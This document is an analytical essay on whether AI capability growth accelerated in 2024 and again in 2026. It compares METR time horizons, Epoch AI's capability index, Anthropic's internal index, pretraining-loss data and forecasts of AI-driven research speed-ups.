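Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, studied tasks that are hard to grade automatically. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what each occupation does, and had 41 models answer examples of them. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded the answers from 1 to 9. A 7 meant that a manager could use the answer without edits. In the second quarter of 2024, frontier models reached that standard on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025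 on more than 70%.

This progress looks extremely fast when expressed as a time horizon, which doubles every 2.7 months, because success hardly depends on task length. Making a task ten times as long lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.27, compared with 1.08 in Mertens and colleagues' re-estimate from METR's data. A small improvement therefore lengthens the horizon a lot, as it does on the flat stretch in METR's tasks.

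The log-odds of success rose by about 0.36 a year. On the flat curve for office work, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by 0.08, so the horizon doubles more than four times a year. On METR's steeper curve, each doubling would lower them by 0.33, and the same improvement would double the horizon only about once every 11 months. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

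Half of the 22 groups of occupations showed no statistically significant link between task length and success. In legal work and in repair and maintenance, the estimated success rate even rose slightly with task length. Time horizons and their doubling times therefore have little meaning in such fields.

Mertens and colleagues fitted one steady trend and did not test for a break. Separate estimates for each quarter lie reasonably close to that trend. However, the series starts in the same quarter as Epoch AI's estimated break, so it has no baseline from before April 2024. It could still show a jump when reasoning models arrived, but o1 was not among the 41 models, and the first reasoning model in the frontier group is DeepSeek-R1, in early 2025. Three quarters of data on either side are too few to rule out a moderate change.

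The format may also hide some of the gains. Models had to answer in at most 700 words, with all the necessary information in the prompt. They could not open files, use software or work through a job over many steps, as they can in the tests where METR's horizons have grown so quickly.

### Discoveries outside the benchmarks

Researchers can also look for a speed-up by counting results instead of testing models. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes of slope around January 2026 in public records of discoveries. Reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply. For example, the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026. METR saw some acceleration in mathematics by August, and AI has solved many more well-known problems since then.

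Progress in optimisation had not clearly sped up. METR examined seven long-running records, including the speed of a commercial solver for planning problems and the playing strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware. Stockfish had gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no acceleration. This is surprising because a computer can easily check these results, so if automatic checking were enough to produce a speed-up, these records should show one.

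Counts of discoveries also depend on how much people spend looking for them. Anthropic, for example, offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, so part of the increase may come from a larger search. The timing also differs from that of the benchmark results. Most of the changes date from 2026, when models had become good enough to contribute, so they reveal little about how fast models were improving in 2024. One exception is the list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which were already being solved more often in 2024. METR has no good explanation for that increase and considers the dates unreliable.

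The table lists what the capability measures can show about a change in 2024. Rates are doubling times in months unless otherwise noted.

| Domain | Measure | Span of data | Earlier rate | Recent rate | Break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Time Horizon 1.1 | 2019–2025 | 7 (to GPT-4) | 3 (since 2024) | Found; size disputed |
| Mathematics | Index of single questions | 2023–2026 | – | Reasoning models 2–3 times as fast as others | Found |
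| Machine-learning puzzles | WeirdML V2 | 2023–2026 | 5 (to mid-2024) | 6.5 (since o1-preview) | Tested; none found |
| Mathematical programming | Project Euler horizon | March 2025–March 2026 | – | 2.5 | Untestable |
| Cybersecurity | 50% horizon, 291 tasks | 2019–2026 | About 14 (implied) | 5.7 (since 2024) | Faster, but no formal test |
| Cybersecurity | 80% horizon, UK government tasks | Late 2024–February 2026 | – | 4.7 | Untestable in this span |
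| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | July 2023–July 2025 | Odds grow 5-fold a year | 4-fold, then 8-fold | Too few early scores |
| Computer use | OSWorld | Benchmark dates from 2024 | – | Between 2.5 and 17 | Untestable |
| Video | Horizon based on clip length | Mostly 2024 onwards | – | Between 2.5 and 17 | Untestable |
| Self-driving | Driving time without intervention | Up to 2025 | – | Slowest of the nine benchmarks | Not tested |
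| Office work | Answers graded by workers | April 2024–September 2025 | – | 2.7, or 8–10 percentage points a year | Not tested; no earlier baseline |

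## A lasting faster rate, a one-off lift or a further speed-up

If progress did speed up in 2024, forecasts depend on whether the new pace lasts, slows once reasoning training has produced most of its gains, or increases again. In February 2026, METR's data fit all three possibilities. Models released since then are evidence against an early plateau. Anthropic's models have improved faster since late 2025 than before, but researchers disagree about whether the whole field has sped up a second time.

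### Two S-shaped curves multiplied together

The most developed case for a fading lift comes from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They treat the time horizon as the product of two technologies, each of which levels off:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Here h is the 50% time horizon of a model released on date d, b is the strength of the underlying base model, and r is the strength of its reasoning. Both b and r follow S-shaped curves between 0 and 1: b(d) = σ(δ₁d + δ₂) and r(d) = σ(θ₁d + θ₂), where σ is the logistic function from METR's formula. The reasoning term applies only to models that were trained to reason and have reasoning switched on. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much the base model and reasoning each contribute.

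Ge and colleagues fitted the formula to METR's results for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). An S-shaped curve rises fastest at its midpoint and then slows. The team estimates that base models passed their midpoint on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview came out, and that reasoning would reach its midpoint on 6 June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

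They also prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves first grows exponentially, then more slowly, and finally stops. This is hard to reconcile with a speed-up in 2024. With two equally steep curves, the slope of the product's logarithm can only fall, from 2 to 1 when one curve levels off and then to 0 when the other does. An upward bend has to come from the parts of the formula that the proof leaves out: the 1 inside the bracket, which means weak reasoning adds almost nothing, and the on-off switch, which lets reasoning enter with a jump.

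The paper compares several curves by their mean squared error. The square roots, in minutes, are easier to read:

| Curve | Typical miss |
|---|---|
| One S-curve for the whole horizon | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning as S-curves | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning as flexible splines | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning as exponentials | 54 minutes |

These errors are weak evidence about the true shape. When γ₂ is close to zero, the curve in the last row becomes a plain exponential, so a least-squares fit of it could never have a larger error than METR's. Its error is three times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted the three base-and-reasoning curves to success and failure on individual tasks, then measured the errors in minutes afterwards. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

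When error is measured in minutes, the total also depends almost entirely on the newest models, because a 20-minute miss for GPT-5 adds far more to it than a hundredfold miss for GPT-2. A rough refit of the single S-curve gives a ceiling of about three and a half hours and puts GPT-4's horizon at well under a minute, although METR measured 5.4 minutes.

METR had already objected to such fits on its time-horizon page because the left half of an S-curve looks exponential. Until growth visibly slows, small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

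### What later models did to the plateau

Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data set, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks, well above the single S-curve's ceiling of about 210 minutes. METR published that result on 19 December 2025, before the paper, which is dated 9 February 2026. METR's interval for the model was very wide, so this result alone cast doubt on the S-curve but did not refute it.

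The two-part model allows more growth. Its forecast begins to diverge from METR's line on 3 July 2026, when that line is at a little under five hours. By then base progress is past its midpoint and reasoning has just reached its own, so under the formula the horizon can at most quadruple from there. If base progress had almost levelled off, the horizon could only about double, to roughly ten hours.

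Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February. Even the lowest of Barry's alternative estimates, 5 hours 20 minutes, is above what both curves predicted for July. The later Claude Mythos Preview had a measured horizon of at least 16 hours. These results don't rule out the highest ceiling the formula allows, but they make the lower ceiling unlikely. They also count against METR's seven-month trend, which gave similar predictions to the two-part model over this period and was just as far below the results.

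The general idea holds up better under this test than the dates do. If every technology levels off, progress depends on finding the next one, and a curve fitted to past horizons cannot show when that will happen. But Ge and colleagues also say that progress in base models was already slowing by late 2024, and OpenAI's data on pretraining, discussed below, show the opposite for 2026.

### Four futures that fit the same past

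An independent Bayesian reanalysis, also from February 2026, reached the more modest conclusion that four possible paths for the average ability of new models fitted METR's results almost equally well, with models up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) included. The paths were a straight line (which corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon), a quadratic, a power law and a curve that saturates. Their forecasts were far apart. The saturating curve almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the other three always did eventually.

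The reanalysis allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. The reanalysis also allowed each AI model to be better or worse than the curve predicted for its release date. This is realistic, but it probably makes the four curves hard to tell apart. The reanalysis compared them by their predictions for tasks left out of the fit, and the curve has little effect on those predictions once a model's ability has been estimated from its results on other tasks.

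A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the curves would fit the early years badly. The researcher guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best. The analyst then refitted all four curves to the combined data. The gap between the best and worst scores shrank from about six points to three, so adding the older models did not help to choose between the curves. The combined data also had a kink before Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no smooth curve fit well. The analyst did not try a line with a break, partly because each fit took a long time to run.

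The four curves therefore did not show whether the models of 2024 and 2025 reflected a temporary lift, a steady fast rate or a rising rate. Forecasters had to choose among these on other grounds.

### The forecast of a return to seven months

Shortly after METR released Time Horizon 1.1, one forecaster estimated that horizons were doubling every three and a half months, or growing about tenfold a year. Based on computing costs, the forecaster expected growth to slow during 2026 and return fully to seven-month doublings in 2027.

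The argument rests on reinforcement learning having used only a small share of training computation at first, which Ord also points out. If that share was 1%, developers could increase the computation used for reinforcement learning a hundredfold while only doubling the total, but the next tenfold increase would multiply the total by five and a half. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole computing budget.

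On this view, the gains would remain after the pace fell back. Two years of three-and-a-half-month doublings leave horizons about ten times as long as seven-month doublings would have, which is a lead of two years at the slower pace. The forecaster also took the episode as evidence that progress depends less on total computation than people had assumed, since developers had gained those two years without spending much more. The forecaster was tentative, though, and allowed that better tools, or models that help with research, might make progress faster instead.

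### METR's tasks run out

METR's time horizons were the natural test of this forecast, but in spring 2026 its task suite became too easy. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long, so with one attempt at each, one more success or failure would change the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. METR added the model to its chart on 8 May, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

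Claude Opus 4.5 had a corrected horizon of 293 minutes. If Mythos Preview, about four and a half months later, had a horizon of 16 hours, the horizon doubled every 78 days between the two models. It doubled every 38 days at the upper end of the interval for Mythos Preview and every 168 days at the lower end. That range includes both a further speed-up and a slowdown most of the way back to the old pace.

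Joel Becker of METR had already said of the Claude Opus 4.6 result, in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, that METR's staff were "increasingly nervous about the measurements that we're putting out there". The longer tasks in Kinniment and colleagues' November update extend the scale upwards. But scores on new tasks cannot simply be added to an old trend line, since METR's January revision had shortened the doubling time by a fifth without any new progress.

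The fitted trend for models since 2023 hardly changed. METR's estimate of the doubling time in January was 131 days, and Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a set of charts on AI progress, gives 129 days with data up to April 2026. This is consistent with a lasting faster rate, but it rules out little else because a few new models can't change such a trend much.

### The ECI from January to December

The ECI had no such ceiling. The table below compares the best score on each date with the straight line that Epoch AI fitted to record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026. The last column gives the range in which the next record should fall nine times out of ten, allowing for errors in the scores and the scatter of models around the line.

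| Date | Best model so far | ECI | Reasoning line | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 155.0 | 152–159 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 158.2 | 155–163 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 160.1 | 157–165 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 159–167 |
| 13 August | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 164.5 | 161–170 |
| Mid-September | GPT-6 Astra | 166 (later 169) | 165.8 | 162–171 |
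| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 167.9 | 164–174 |
| 3 December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 168.8 | 165–175 |

One or two releases can make the index seem to plateau or take off. In August, no model had beaten Claude Fable 5 for two months, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had come within a point and a half of it in July. The best score was two points below the line, about seven weeks behind. By November, GPT-6 Astra had closed the gap and Claude Fable 5.2 had gone six points above the line, about five months ahead.

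The forecast of slower growth did badly on this measure in 2026. The old pace, a doubling of the time horizon every seven months, corresponds to about 8.6 ECI points a year at five points per doubling. If that pace had returned in December 2025, the frontier would have been near 164 a year later, ten points below the actual score. The forecaster expected the full slowdown only in 2027, so it could still happen, but it would start from a higher level and a faster pace.

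Epoch AI revised the index in November, which makes comparisons across that date harder. Globaia lists GPT-4 at 122 points on the revised index, down from 126 in Epoch AI's September data. The change affects the 2024 break more than the 2026 scores, because the slow trend before the break depends heavily on GPT-4's score. Lowering that score to 122 and changing nothing else raises the non-reasoning trend from 6.4 points a year to about 8.2. Reasoning models then improve 1.7 times as fast as the others, instead of 2.2 times.

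Most of the flat year after GPT-4 would disappear as well, because the frontier would rise by more than four points from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus instead of 0.3. Changing the score of one model from March 2023 can therefore alter the measured break more than any result from 2026.

### Anthropic's index and METR's estimate

The claim of a second speed-up comes mainly from one company's data. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which can include models it has not released. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026), it fitted a straight line to the scores of its eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which rose by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was one point above the line, within the usual scatter, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, about five months ahead of the trend.

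METR judged in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

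The main evidence is that AECI scores began rising faster after October 2025. When METR includes Anthropic's unreleased models, the rate goes from about 15 points a year to about 29, a ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true ratio were near 1.3 or 3. As with the April 2024 break, the range of results from different data and methods is about as wide as the confidence interval.

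METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work.

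Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where they relied on the removed evidence. It also writes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In August, Anthropic had said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, although it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*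 (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### One speed-up per company

In a comment added to the long-running forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's assessment, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that the frontier did not double its pace twice, from about 8 points a year to 15 and then to 29, as the two reported breaks might suggest. In this account, OpenAI's models roughly doubled their pace in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, and each company then led the frontier. The second break would have occurred because large-scale reasoning training reached Anthropic a year late.

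Epoch AI's September scores allow a rough test. The table shows, for each of three developers, the average yearly rise in ECI points between the models named.

| Developer | To autumn 2024 | To autumn 2025 | To mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 (GPT-4 to GPT-4o) | 15 (o1-mini to GPT-5) | 17 (GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 12 (Claude 2 to the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 14 (to Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 22 (to Claude Fable 5) |
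| Google | 20 (Gemini 1.0 Pro to 1.5 Pro) | 18 (to Gemini 3 Pro) | 6 (to Gemini 3.7 Flash) |

The pattern mostly supports nostalgebraist. OpenAI's pace changed in 2024 and hardly at all afterwards, while Anthropic's changed only after September 2025. Google's did not speed up at either date, though its last rate ends with an August model from the cheaper Flash line and leaves out the autumn's Gemini 4 models. Each rate depends on two scores, and errors in those scores can easily shift it by several points.

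A frontier can speed up in this way even if no company does. If a developer with a steeper trend overtakes one with a shallower trend, the record then follows the steeper one. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes the same effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share did.

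The pattern is more convincing than the explanation that reasoning training was delayed. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. It scored 7.5 ECI points above its predecessor, released four months earlier, which is about the same gain as in other pairs of ordinary and reasoning models. Over the next seven months, Anthropic's best score rose by only five points. If reasoning training caused the late-2025 break, the company must have been using much more of a method it had already adopted. The slow seven months also came just before METR's break, so part of the later speed-up may be catching up.

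In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. These figures help to separate the stages of training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of them alongside AECI scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
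|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Nearly the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Each company measures loss on its own code, so the two companies' losses are not comparable, but differences within a company are. OpenAI's models gained 22 points in the eleven months from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in pretraining loss. The three Claude models gained ten points in eight months, also at nearly constant loss. Their rate was just under 15 points a year, the same as METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace before the break. Most of the gains at both companies therefore came from training after pretraining or from more computation per answer,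 and Anthropic was already making such gains in 2024.

METR's lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers raises the same question. If Anthropic was behind in 2025, part of its later speed-up was catching up, and 1.4 is the better estimate for the field. If other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, 1.4 is too low. On the public index, the frontier rose by about 22 points a year from GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to Claude Fable 5.2. That is 1.5 times the slope of the reasoning line, so far close to METR's lower figure, but the result depends on one model and on scores from before and after the November revision.

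### A larger model or a steeper trend

Mythos Preview's lead over the Anthropic trend could also be a one-off lift from a larger model size. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart several ways, treating Mythos as a larger model family than Opus. A jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fit the points quite well. METR's assessment counts against a jump with no change in slope, but a jump combined with a moderate speed-up is harder to exclude.

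Comparing only models from the Opus family avoids part of this problem. In Epoch AI's data, the family's score rose by 13.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5, and by 17.5 points a year from there to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The second rate is about 1.3 times the first, which is at the bottom of the range METR considers plausible. The jump may have affected Opus too, though, because a company can use its largest model to train smaller ones.

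The size of training runs gives limited support to a one-off jump. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心 on Kaplan's post, quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, and often far less. There could be an exception, such as Mythos, but one exceptionally large run cannot explain all the gains if many of them came from modest runs. The same report describes an unreleased Anthropic model from November that scored well above Claude Fable 5.2.

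Globaia reports calculations by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which started from METR's estimates that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for 80% of the speed-up. The group concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times. If the current pace holds, 2027 will bring about two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, but the group's model gives four to five years' worth if each gain in speed leads to the next. In a commentary that Globaia also summarises, the organisation Scheme points out that a one-time jump fits the data as well as a feedback loop does.

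### Faster pretraining at OpenAI

OpenAI's pretraining results are a separate sign of a further speed-up, in a part of training that Ge and colleagues expected to be levelling off. In November 2026 the company published the log-perplexity, another form of pretraining loss, of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on code kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to these results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

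The slow fall until early 2026 fits the view that base models were improving less, but the fast fall since then does not. A ratio of seven is far larger than any slope ratio for the ECI or METR's horizons, but this bend shares some weaknesses with the April 2024 one. Analysts found its date by fitting the data, and the models released since then cover less than a year.

Loss is also an unreliable measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's index. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't capture any of the effects of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's ECI scores up to GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, show nothing close to a sevenfold change, though models trained after the bend would have had little time to come out by then.
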